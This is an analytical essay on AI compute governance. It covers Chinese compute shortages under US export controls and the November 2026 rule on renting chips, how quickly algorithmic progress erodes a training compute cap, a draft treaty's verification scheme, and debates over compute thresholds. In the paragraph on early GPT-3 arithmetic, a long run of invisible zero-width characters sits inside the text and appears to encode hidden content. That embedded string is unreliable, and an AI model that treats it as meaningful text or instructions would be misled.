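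Chinese AI companies have repeatedly reported shortages of compute. Tencent's president told analysts that the company would have to slow the training of its Hunyuan models and delay updates. Alibaba's chief executive said its shortage could worsen over the next two years. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers shortly after releasing Kimi K3 in July 2026, and apologised in October for limiting customers' use of a newer version. In mid-November, DeepSeek began restricting the length of documents its chatbot would read, and people familiar with the company said it was moving chips to training. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba said that shortages had repeatedly slowed their research over the past year.

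The engineers' accounts are the most useful evidence here because they cover research, not just serving customers. They also fit the view that algorithmic progress depends on compute. But the shortages don't prove that the controls caused them. Amazon also says it won't have enough compute to meet demand in 2026 or 2027, and nobody restricts its purchases. Beijing caused part of China's shortage by discouraging companies from buying H200s that Washington was willing to let them buy.

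ByteDance and Alibaba wanted more American chips. They applied for permission to put 1.12 million H200s in data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. American officials returned the applications without acting on them. The chips would have added about as much compute as China's entire rented supply.

On balance, the controls have made compute scarcer in China, which has slowed some research, but they haven't kept Chinese models more than about a year behind for long. Neither result is surprising if China has about a sixteenth to a seventh of America's compute, some access to better models and very capable engineers.

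### The November 2026 rule

The largest gap in the controls was that Chinese companies could rent computing power, and the US government left this gap open for years. The October 2023 rule banned exports to other countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but didn't specify whether selling computing time to a Chinese company counted. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggested in May that the inaction may have been deliberate, because rental let American cloud companies keep their Chinese customers and gave the government some idea of what those customers were doing.

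That changed after a scandal about Nvidia chips reaching China through Megaspeed. On 16 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls for the Commerce Department, released a rule on remote access that took effect three days later. BIS (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. BIS also claims that its 2023 rule had already prohibited such rentals, which will probably surprise many companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

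Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know the data centre will give companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. The rule covers single data centres and linked ones that share work. If each chip worked as fast as those in DeepSeek's original run, 760 H100s could train another V3 in about five months. That is far too few chips to train a current frontier model, but enough to train a model that was good by 2024 standards.

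Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that data centres already renting out more than this must get a licence within 90 days or face future export restrictions. Guidance issued on 1 December gives the deadline as 17 February 2027. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers. Chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if a data centre later rents them to Chinese customers (National Law Review, 2026).

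The rule leaves some large gaps. It exempts compute used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that a user sees. DayOne runs the two largest Malaysian sites that ChinaTalk links to Chinese tenants, and it gets 69% of its revenue from a company that is probably ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. If officials interpret the exemption generously, much of the capacity at those sites could stay available. The rule also doesn't clearly cover data centres inside the United States. In ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, welcomes the rule but warns that closing some loopholes makes the others more important.

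### How much delay might the rule cause?

ChinaTalk estimates that every ten percentage points of rented compute the rule removes will set back China's frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028. Its headline estimate of a six-month delay assumes that the rule stops only part of the rental. ChinaTalk acknowledges that the delay in capability is probably shorter than the delay in compute.

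Before the rule, the Institute for Progress forecast that China's compute would grow from 4.6 million to 8.8 million H100-equivalents during 2027, with 2.8 million of the final total rented. Losing all the rented chips would leave 6 million, so k is about 1.5. At the forecast growth rate, China would need about seven months to make up the lost compute. Because methods also improve, the delay formula implies that this loss delays capability by only about two months. The delay would be longer if methods depend on compute, and shorter if companies find other chips.

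The loss would vary widely between companies. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance reportedly have large stockpiles and can outbid others for domestic chips. Smaller companies have fewer alternatives. According to Lin, a person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that losing all overseas compute could lengthen the time between Moonshot's major releases from about six months to more than a year. The national delay could still be small, because a company that rents most of its training compute could lose several times as much as the average.

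Reuters also reported on 26 November that Zhipu was behind schedule on GLM-5.5, which it had expected to release that month. One source said the new restrictions could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule had been in force for only a week, and existing providers still had until February, so it can hardly explain why the model was already late. Some suppliers pulled back early, however. Oracle cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent at the beginning of November, and banks began reconsidering loans for a Singaporean company that planned to buy Nvidia chips for ByteDance. The crackdown on distillation may have contributed to Zhipu's delay as well.

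### What would settle the argument?

The lag between countries will not provide useful evidence for a while. Even before the rule, China's compute was due to grow only 1.9-fold in 2027, while the world's capacity grew 2.6-fold in the most recent year that Epoch AI measured. If both rates hold, the difference in compute growth alone should widen the lag by about a month and a half in 2027. Removing all rented chips would add the two months estimated above, for a total of three or four months, which would still fall within the range of gaps since 2023. However, if Chinese companies did lose access to foreign chips and models and the lag still stayed at four to seven months until 2029, that would be strong evidence that they can do without much of the compute.

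Castro's argument depends more on Huawei. According to the Wall Street Journal report, DeepSeek is training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's chips. A competitive V5 would show that Chinese chips can support frontier training, but not that Huawei can make enough of them. Castro's argument also requires Huawei's output to grow faster than Nvidia's. If Huawei's output instead falls towards 1% of Nvidia's by 2028, the controls on chipmaking machines and memory will have mattered more than the boost to demand for Huawei's chips.

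Partial enforcement could also make the test meaningless. Chinese companies are already looking for ways to rent computing power in the United States and Europe through local firms without obvious ties to China. But Nvidia announced on 30 November that it had deployed technology to track the location of its chips, which should make smuggling harder. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, Rhodium Group considers both strict enforcement and a looser, deal-making approach to China, and thinks something in between is more likely. If Chinese models keep up under that kind of policy, both sides could claim to have been right.

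Washington restricted chip rentals as American developers tightened their defences against distillation, so either could explain a longer lag. Chan told Lin that blocking distillation should first affect interim updates, which depend on post-training, while losing rented chips should mainly affect the large pretraining runs behind flagship models. Comparing Chinese companies may better separate the two causes. Paul Triolo, a consultant, says that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more than others on overseas data centres. If they fall behind Chinese rivals that face the same limits on distillation but rent fewer chips, the loss of rented chips will be the most likely reason.

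## How long would a cap on training compute hold?

Export controls are meant to keep one country behind another, and they can succeed even while both countries' models improve. A compute cap forbids everyone from training with more than a set amount of compute, usually so that nobody builds a dangerous capability. Falling compute requirements are a much bigger problem for a cap than for export controls. If a capability comes to need a tenth of the compute it once did, the gap between two rivals may stay the same, but a cap set at a fifth of the old requirement no longer prevents anyone from building it.

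A cap also has to cover everyone who could reach the capability. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, they think the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

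### Who reaches a new capability first?

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe how capabilities spread with a simple model. A developer spends i dollars on compute. The price of hardware determines how many operations that buys (the function f_h), and the quality of the algorithms determines what performance p those operations achieve (the function f_a):

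$$p = f_a\big(f_h(i)\big)$$

As both functions improve, reaching a given performance costs less, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. Under the performance effect, the same money also buys a better model than before, so whoever spends the most can move ahead again. Large companies therefore tend to reach a new capability first, followed by companies with moderate budgets and eventually by individuals. By the time an individual can train a model with that capability, the large companies have much better models.

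This sequence gives everyone else some warning. Governments can use the interval to prepare if they make the leading developers test their models and report the results. For example, they could have synthetic DNA companies screen their orders, or use the leaders' models to find security flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

The head start is less useful where attack is much easier than defence. Pilz and colleagues worry especially about biology, because even a very good protein model may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. The warning time also disappears if the leader publishes its model's parameters or a thief copies them. Some dangerous tools may never need a large training run. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. And if nobody can control the model, it hardly helps that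 a leading company builds it first.

A cap stops the largest developers from staying ahead by training bigger models, while smaller developers can keep scaling up until they reach it. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $2 million at the rental price DeepSeek assumed for V3. Under a cap of that size, almost any well-funded company could be the first to reach a new capability, and governments would learn less from watching a few leaders. Pilz and colleagues expect a voluntary pause among developers to work only while few of them have the capability. They think a longer pause would require global coordination and strict oversight of compute, and might still fail.

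### How fast does a cap wear out?

Suppose a dangerous capability would take 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, and this requirement falls by a factor of r each year. It then takes log k / log r years to fall by a factor of k. The table uses r values of 3 (the usual estimate for language models), 6 (the estimate from the common benchmark scale), and 16 and 60 (the two catch-up estimates).

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough | Years until 10²³ FLOP is enough | Years until 10²² FLOP is enough |
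|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 6.3 | 8.4 |
| 6-fold | 2.6 | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| 16-fold | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 60-fold | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

In this example, a cap at 10²⁴ FLOP starts with a hundredfold margin and loses all of it in one to four years. A cap ten times lower would last about two years longer at the slowest rate but only seven months longer at the fastest.

If there is no cap and a leader trains the first such model with 10²⁶ FLOP, the same figures imply that the world has between 1.7 and 6.3 years of warning before a group with a thousandth of that compute can train one too.

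Cheaper chips shorten these periods for anyone limited by money. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that computing performance per dollar doubles about every two years. Together with threefold yearly algorithmic progress, this makes a fixed capability about 4.2 times cheaper each year, and a thousand times cheaper in under five years. Cheaper chips don't change a legal limit counted in FLOP, but they reduce what it costs to break it.

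### Which rate would apply?

The two catch-up rates are probably too high for a capability that nobody has built, because if the cap works, developers have no stronger model to copy and no wasteful first training run to improve on.

Models trained before the cap would still exist, though. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many of them openly available. The catch-up rates apply in full to recreating what those models can do. Anyone trying to build a slightly more capable model could also start from one of them instead of training from scratch.

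The scale effect works in the cap's favour. In the earlier formula A = B × C^s, methods help less in smaller runs. To reach the same capability with less compute, a developer must therefore make up for the smaller run and also for the weaker methods. If B grows by a factor g_B each year, the compute needed falls each year by a factor of

$$g_B^{\,1/(1+s)}$$

If half of past algorithmic progress came from growing compute, progress under a cap would be only about 1.5-fold a year, and the hundredfold margin would last 12 years instead of 4.2. But the training time needed to match GPT-2, a more direct measure of progress towards a fixed target, fell about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the margin would last five years. Progress under a cap may be slower than that, because researchers working on small models were able to borrow ideas that developers had tested in much larger runs.

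A cap would also give researchers a stronger reason to look for efficient methods. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists as open questions whether blocking access to compute would speed up algorithmic progress and how much that progress depends on compute for experiments.

For a cap with no limits on research, a rate between 2.5-fold and sixfold a year seems the most defensible. At that rate, the hundredfold margin would last about two and a half to five years, though automated research could shorten that considerably. The size of the margin is also a guess, since nobody knows in advance how much compute a dangerous capability will take.

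### A treaty built around a cap

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours halting frontier AI development, have drafted a full treaty of this kind. The treaty is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, AI that is substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, until researchers know how to make it safe. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and either could veto decisions by its technical body.

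| Type of training | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| New model, up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| New model, 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developer submits code and data in advance; American and Chinese inspectors must both approve; only listed methods allowed |
| New model, above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to place it in a declared data centre within 120 days. Inspectors there would use cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared work to check that nobody was secretly training a model. Factories that make AI chips would also be monitored. Companies could keep running their existing models.

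The cluster limit is meant to support the FLOP limits. On fairly optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s take a week to perform 10²² FLOP, so someone with a permitted, unmonitored cluster could easily pass the lower threshold without telling anyone. Breaking the cap would be much slower, because the same chips take two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP.

That protection weakens as training methods improve. The same 16 chips could perform about 5 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, so they could train a model with the capability in the example once the compute required had fallen 200-fold. That would take 4.8 years if the requirement fell threefold each year, or three years if it fell sixfold. The training run would be illegal, but inspectors would not be on site to detect it.

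The proposed cap has already become less effective. Scher and colleagues set it slightly below the training compute of models that were near the frontier in August 2025. Their example was DeepSeek-V3, which was released in December 2024 and used 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the compute needed to match a given model falls threefold each year, matching V3 in December 2026 takes about a third of what the cap allows. The draft lets the technical body lower the thresholds, and Scher and colleagues regard their numbers as guesses that negotiators would revise.

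### Why training is the thing to cap

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) examines what could make such a plan unworkable before governments decide they want it. Barnett helped write the draft treaty and ran the simulations of research caps described earlier. He argues that a government has to act before anyone trains a dangerous model, because a finished model can run on a few chips and containing it would mean monitoring small clusters as well as large ones.

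Deleting the model wouldn't solve the problem, because no one knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy is gone. Ordinary training already creates many copies on different chips.

Barnett also counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could do enough AI research to help build a more harmful one. This makes the deadline earlier, perhaps before anyone outside the field would see a model as dangerous. He concludes that governments should start now to track chips and develop ways to monitor them, even if they never impose a cap.

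### Does a cap need limits on research?

Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI progress for "more than a few months". He bases this on estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

Whether Barnett is right depends on what the government wants to restrain. If it wants to stop models from improving at all, a few months is about right, because better methods would keep improving models of the permitted size. If methods improve threefold a year, six months of progress has the same effect as a 1.7-fold increase in compute. At 60-fold a year, it has the effect of an almost eightfold increase. If the government wants to prevent one capability that needs a hundred times the permitted compute, a cap could hold for years without any limits on research. Barnett would answer that nobody can measure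 that margin, so a government that relied on it would be gambling. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that every cap without research limits would fail within months.

A short pause may not need such limits. Barnett and Scher suggest using one to negotiate a longer moratorium and build the monitoring for it. The compute requirement probably wouldn't fall far in that time unless somebody made an unusual discovery.

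Scher and colleagues worry about unusual discoveries. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to almost two years of progress at the usual rate. A jump like this might come with little warning, leaving the coalition less time to lower its thresholds than steady progress would. A different approach to AI might not need many specialised chips.

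The proposed limits on training would do little to prevent such discoveries. The treaty lets anyone keep 16 H100s unmonitored, twice the limit that ruled out about half of the methods in Barnett's simulations. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 16 H100s could repeat all the training reported in the original transformer paper in about 42 minutes. Using a hundred times as much compute, to allow for failed attempts, would take about three days.

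So the treaty also restricts research on methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, on methods for training outside monitored sites, and on better AI chips. Narrower research, such as work on medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

These limits could be useful even if imperfect. If they halved the rate of progress on a logarithmic scale, every period in the table would double. A threefold yearly fall would become about 1.7-fold, and the hundredfold margin would last more than eight years. Stopping most funding and publication might achieve much of this slowdown, since most researchers want to work legally and build on each other's results.

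### Could anyone verify the limits?

Large research programmes would be fairly easy to detect. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to frontier development. Inspectors could interview these people and track where they work, and auditors could work inside former AI companies. If many of them suddenly left for an unexplained government project, foreign intelligence agencies would probably notice. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs, offers some precedent.

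Inspectors would also see the code for every registered run above 10²² FLOP. An unfamiliar method in that code would suggest that someone had done forbidden research. These inspections would catch careless developers and companies trying to profit from a discovery, but not a group that never registered its runs.

Small projects are much harder to find. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could work on a different approach to AI. They also estimate that millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, far too many to interview. Governments that refuse to let inspectors into military data centres may also keep them out of classified research programmes. Barnett points out that this causes trouble even if no secret programme exists, because the other side can't be sure of that.

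The boundary of forbidden research would also be hard to draw. Scher and colleagues count selecting and generating data among the methods used to create frontier models, which makes sense because much recent progress seems to have come from data. But a team cleaning text for a permitted medical model may do almost the same work as a team preparing data for a forbidden model.

AI systems that do research would undermine most of these checks. Interviews and employment records show what people are doing, but a developer could leave much of the work to copies of a model. The treaty allows companies to run existing models, partly because Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that those models weren't obviously capable of advancing AI research much. That judgment is harder to defend now that Anthropic says AI systems complete about a quarter of its research and development work under only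 high-level human supervision. A cap adopted today might therefore have to restrict what existing models do, which Barnett considers much harder than restricting training.

Barnett considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, but he thinks governments could recover from poor chip monitoring. Inspectors can find hidden chips and move them to declared sites, but they can't remove researchers' knowledge of an efficient method.

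### Small clusters and distributed training

Developers usually train a large model in one place because the chips have to exchange results constantly over very fast connections. Researchers at frontier companies and elsewhere are working on distributed training, which spreads a run across separate sites that communicate less. If this works well enough, capping the size of each cluster would no longer limit the size of a training run.

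The limit would then have to be much lower, and small clusters are the hardest to find. Scher and colleagues think governments could locate data centres with 10,000 chips fairly easily. They are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. Their draft already limits both the memory and the speed of unmonitored clusters, partly to hinder distributed training. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for suspicious traffic, though he accepts that a competent adversary might avoid detection.

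Algorithmic progress would force the coalition to keep lowering the limit even without distributed training. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, maintaining the same protection would mean cutting the permitted cluster from 16 H100s to about five after one year. After four years, the limit would be a fifth of an H100, roughly the power of a top gaming card. The coalition would then have to inspect people's homes or accept that the cap no longer worked. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

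### Can the rules simply follow the frontier?

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on chips with built-in, tamper-resistant monitoring, are less worried about falling compute requirements. They argue that the same advances also improve the largest models, so developers with the most compute stay ahead and can use their better models to counter the risks from weaker ones. International rules would then only have to govern "the ever-moving frontier", and governments could keep renegotiating the thresholds as technology changed.

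They also think that training very powerful models across large numbers of home computers will probably never be feasible. But they mean "very powerful" relative to the best models of the time. A model far behind the frontier in 2032 could still have a capability that governments had tried to ban in 2026.

The argument works well for safety rules aimed at the leading developers. If new dangers appear first in the largest models, a regulator who always covers those models will see most of the dangers early. The argument also works for keeping a balance of power between countries, because that balance depends on their relative capabilities. In both cases, the threshold can rise as models grow, and it doesn't matter much that hobbyists can now train models that were impressive five years ago.

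The argument doesn't work for a permanent ban on a particular capability, because the compute threshold for that has to fall every year, even if the frontier is rising. The defensive part of the argument also depends on leading developers continuing to build better models, which a cap would prevent. If every developer were held to 10²⁴ FLOP, those with the most chips could still run more copies of their models for defence, but they would gradually lose the advantage of having trained better ones.

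Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that even small amounts of unregistered compute might turn out to threaten international security. They think there would by then be too many consumer chips in circulation to recall, so governments would have to rely on police and intelligence agencies to stop the people misusing them.

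## Is compute still the easiest input to observe and control?

Caps, treaties and export controls require governments to find out who has compute and to withhold it from some of them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard argument that governments can do this, which is that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and has a very concentrated supply chain.

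Compute is detectable because frontier training needs thousands of chips, along with the power and cooling to run them. Amazon announced a cluster of 20,000 H100s in 2023 that would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that the world had only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts that year.

Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can disconnect a user, and two developers can't use the same capacity at the same time. It is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and look up each type's speed. Its supply chain is also concentrated. ASML, a Dutch company, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan made about 90% of the advanced chips that contract manufacturers produced in 2020, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics chips. A few governments can therefore influence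 most of the world's supply of advanced chips through these three companies.

Sastry and colleagues rated the other inputs on the same four properties. The ratings are their judgement, not measurements.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
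| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium |

### Could a government control the other inputs?

Data is hard to observe and control. Meta trained its smallest Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens. At roughly four bytes per token, that is 60 terabytes of text, which fits on three large hard drives. Satellites can't spot those drives, and someone can copy the data while the original owner keeps it. An inspector could count the tokens but would learn little from the count about their quality, which accounts for much of the difference between Qwen3 and Llama 2. Almost anyone can also collect text from the web.

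Data written by experts is a partial exception, because developers buy much of it from specialist suppliers such as Scale AI and Surge AI. A government could in principle license those companies as it licenses chip exporters. But a developer could then hire the doctors and programmers directly, whereas it couldn't get around a chip ban by building its own lithography machines to replace ASML's.

Algorithms are even harder to control. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed. Once researchers publish a method, anyone can easily copy the paper. Leading companies now publish less, which lets them keep some methods from rivals for a while, but this doesn't give governments comparable power. The "medium" rating for quantifiability also seems too high, since estimates of yearly algorithmic progress differ so widely.

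Talent is more visible. Researchers have employers, publish papers and apply for visas, and governments already use visas to influence where they work. But there is no good unit for setting a limit on a country's research talent. Citation counts favour older researchers and differ between fields. In a free country, such a limit would also conflict with people's rights to privacy and free association. Researchers can sometimes exercise control themselves, as when protests by Google's employees led the company to withdraw from Project Maven, a defence contract.

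### The best tool can still be a weak one

Suppose critics are right that data and methods matter more than compute. It doesn't follow that governments should target data and methods, because the effect of a restriction depends on how much an input contributes and on how much of it the government can actually withhold. As a rough approximation,

$$\text{share of progress removed} \approx w \times r$$

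where w is the input's share of growth in log E and r is the fraction of that input's growth that the policy prevents.

If compute supplies only 20% of progress and algorithms supply the other 80%, halving the growth of compute removes 10% of progress, and cutting the growth of algorithms by a tenth removes 8%. If those are the largest cuts a government can make, compute is the better target even though it contributes only a quarter as much to progress. With the corrected share of 54% for compute, the same two policies remove 27% and about 5%.

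These values of r are invented, and the formula assumes that the other inputs continue as before. The first policy would reduce progress by less than 10% if a developer can replace chips with better data, and by more if methods depend on compute. Sastry and colleagues make a good case that compute is easier to control than the alternatives. People often conflate this with how much controlling compute achieves, which their case doesn't establish. In the example, the best available policy still leaves 90% of progress in place.

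### Is compute a measure of danger?

Governments have mostly used training compute thresholds to determine which developers have extra legal duties, which is less ambitious than capping compute. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the first such threshold in 2023, requiring developers to report on models above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order when he took office. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP and California's is 10²⁶.

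Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, calls compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argues that small models increasingly outperform much larger ones because of better data, better training methods and tools added after training. On one public leaderboard, the best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from 39% to 77% in two years. Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, easily beats Falcon, with 180 billion.

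Those comparisons use parameter counts, whereas thresholds are set in operations. Falcon's developers trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, far fewer than Meta used for Llama 3. By the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, Falcon took about five times as much compute as the small Llama, although it has 22 times as many parameters. The example still supports Hooker, though less strongly, because a threshold set between the two would have covered the weaker model and missed the stronger one.

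She also doubts that anyone can predict which capabilities will appear at a given scale. Scaling laws predict how well a model guesses the next piece of text, but they predict particular skills much less reliably, and researchers often fit them to fewer than 100 models. According to a law-journal article, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, early versions of GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic, and then performance jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Hooker sees such surprises as a reason to distrust any particular threshold, while the article ​​​​‌‌​​​​‌‌​​‌​​​​‌‌​‌​​​​​‌‌​​‌​​​‌‌​​‌‌​​​‌‌​​​​​‌‌​​​​‌​​‌‌​​‌​​​‌‌​‌‌‌​​‌‌​‌​​​‌‌​​​‌​​​‌‌​​​‌​​‌‌​‌‌​​​‌‌​​‌​​‌‌​​​​‌​​‌‌​‌​​​​‌‌​​​‌treats them as a reason to examine the largest models closely, because their developers may not know what those models can do. These conclusions are compatible, since a regulator can be unsure where to draw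 a line and still want to look hardest at models larger than any before them.

Hooker gave a more practical example from biology. The executive order set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. One model, xTrimoPGLM, exceeded it sixfold but did not clearly pose more risk than earlier models. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data.

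Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, replied directly to Hooker. They concede that compute is "only a very crude proxy for risk". It correlates with how well a model predicts text, which correlates with capability, which correlates with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. They still want regulators to use thresholds as a first filter, to decide which models deserve a closer look. Exceeding a threshold should trigger fairly light duties, such as notifying the government and testing the model, and the test results should determine which safeguards the developer needs. American environmental regulators similarly check first whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and carry out a full risk assessment only if it does.

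A first filter also has to work early. A developer can't test a model's capabilities before training it, but can estimate the training compute from its plans and therefore secure the model against theft during training.

This answers Hooker's objection about harmless large models, because a false alarm leads only to some unnecessary testing. It answers her objection about dangerous small models less well, because the filter removes them before anyone examines them. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that new dangers will probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute. If so, regulators will at least learn what to look for. But a threshold that gives good early warning can still miss smaller models that acquire the same capability two years later. Reasoning models can also gain abilities from extra inference, which a count of training compute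 leaves out.

Hooker proposes a threshold that moves automatically, covering perhaps the top 5–10% of models on an index of several measures. The EU similarly defines the risk of poverty as income below 60% of the median, so the line rises with wages. A moving threshold would avoid outdated numbers, but an index that included benchmark scores would be available only after training, so a developer couldn't use it to determine beforehand whether its next training run needed special security.

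### How many models would a threshold cover?

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed compute thresholds if the thresholds stay fixed. They projected the total compute available for AI, assuming growth of about 4.1-fold a year, and assigned 30–40% of it to training models for release. They divided that compute between large and small models using the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, about 90% of recorded training compute went into models that each used at least a tenth as much compute as the largest.

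| Threshold | Models above it in April 2025 | Forecast for the end of 2028 (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

The true numbers could be higher, because the database includes only notable models and leaves out other companies' adapted versions. But the number of models subject to legal duties could be lower, since the EU doesn't regulate models that developers offer only in China, for instance.

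If the threshold were instead kept at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far, it would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year throughout the period. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend something similar in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study written for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that doesn't represent the Commission's position. They think a threshold works best when it picks out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so they would raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ and review it twice a year. On Kumar and Manning's forecast, a single increase wouldn't be enough for long, because about 80 models would have passed the new threshold by the end of 2028.

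Regulators can have good reason to lower the compute threshold, because better methods let developers reach a given capability with less compute. They can also have good reason to raise it, because cheaper chips bring smaller companies above it and society may learn to cope with capabilities that once seemed alarming. As with a cap, the right direction depends on whether regulators want to follow the frontier or cover every model with a particular capability. Covering every such model also means overseeing a rapidly growing number of them.

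A threshold tied to the largest training run is also difficult to set because someone has to know how large that run was. Published estimates for GPT-4.5 differ about 60-fold. If it were the largest run, a threshold at one-tenth of its compute could fall anywhere from 6.4 × 10²⁴ to 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a range that runs from below the EU's present threshold to well above California's.

### What counts as training?

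In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pretraining compute. Later stages usually took about 1% as much, and other companies often fine-tune a model many times, so recounting each version would be tedious. A year later, Heim co-wrote the Joint Research Centre study, which recommends counting all computation that directly contributes to updating the final model's parameters. By then, reasoning models had increased the share of compute used after pretraining. DeepSeek had put about 20% of R1's compute into post-training, and Erben and colleagues admit that they wouldn't have expected such a shift a year earlier.

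Under this rule, computation counts if it updates the model's parameters or creates training material that depends on the model's current state. The second condition matters for AlphaGo Zero, where working out each move during self-play took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP and learning from it took about 10¹¹. Counting only the learning step would have missed more than 99% of the compute. The self-play counts because those games were useful mainly to the version of the network that played them.

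Erben and colleagues would not count the compute used to produce data that many models could use, such as reusable answers that a developer pays to have another company's model write and grade. This saves developers from tracing the history of every dataset, but it also gives them an incentive to move work into reusable datasets. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that every definition rewards designs that comply technically while defeating its purpose. The AI Act's explanatory text leans toward counting the compute used to make such data, since it lists synthetic data generation among the activities to include.

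Developers may also leave out minor operations that together make up less than 20% of the total. This hardly matters numerically when thresholds are a factor of ten apart. But R1's post-training, which turned an ordinary model into a reasoning model, accounts for almost exactly that share. A regulator could therefore have a fairly accurate count and still overlook the stage of training that changed the model most.

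Hooker's question about how to count compute for mixture-of-experts models is simpler to resolve than some other disputes. Counting all of DeepSeek-V3's parameters would put the model above the EU threshold, while counting only those active at a time puts it well below. The second count is right if the threshold refers to operations that chips actually perform.

Erben and colleagues propose that developers report two estimates of a model's compute, one based on its design and one based on the chips and hours used. Across 23 models with both, the estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Outsiders' estimates for closed models have agreed much less closely.

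### What can outsiders see in 2026?

Buildings are still the easiest part of AI development to observe. The satellite study of the Horinger site in China, described earlier, estimated its computing capacity without the owner's help. Power supply also limits how many chips a site can run. A standard server with eight H100s draws about 10.2 kilowatts, so 100 megawatts can run at most about 78,000 of those chips, and fewer if some of that power is used for cooling.

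It is much harder to work out from this what the owner has trained. Even if an observer knew that a site's 78,000 H100s had all worked on one model, a training run of two to five months at 35–50% of top speed could have used anywhere from 1.4 × 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The site would also look much the same from above if the chips had spent those months answering customers' questions and trained nothing. Sastry and colleagues accept that identifying the models inside a data centre would require its operator to monitor and report what customers do, which would reduce customers' privacy. They also note that an owner could hide a site underground or inside another industrial building, though nobody had yet shown that this could be done for an AI supercomputer.

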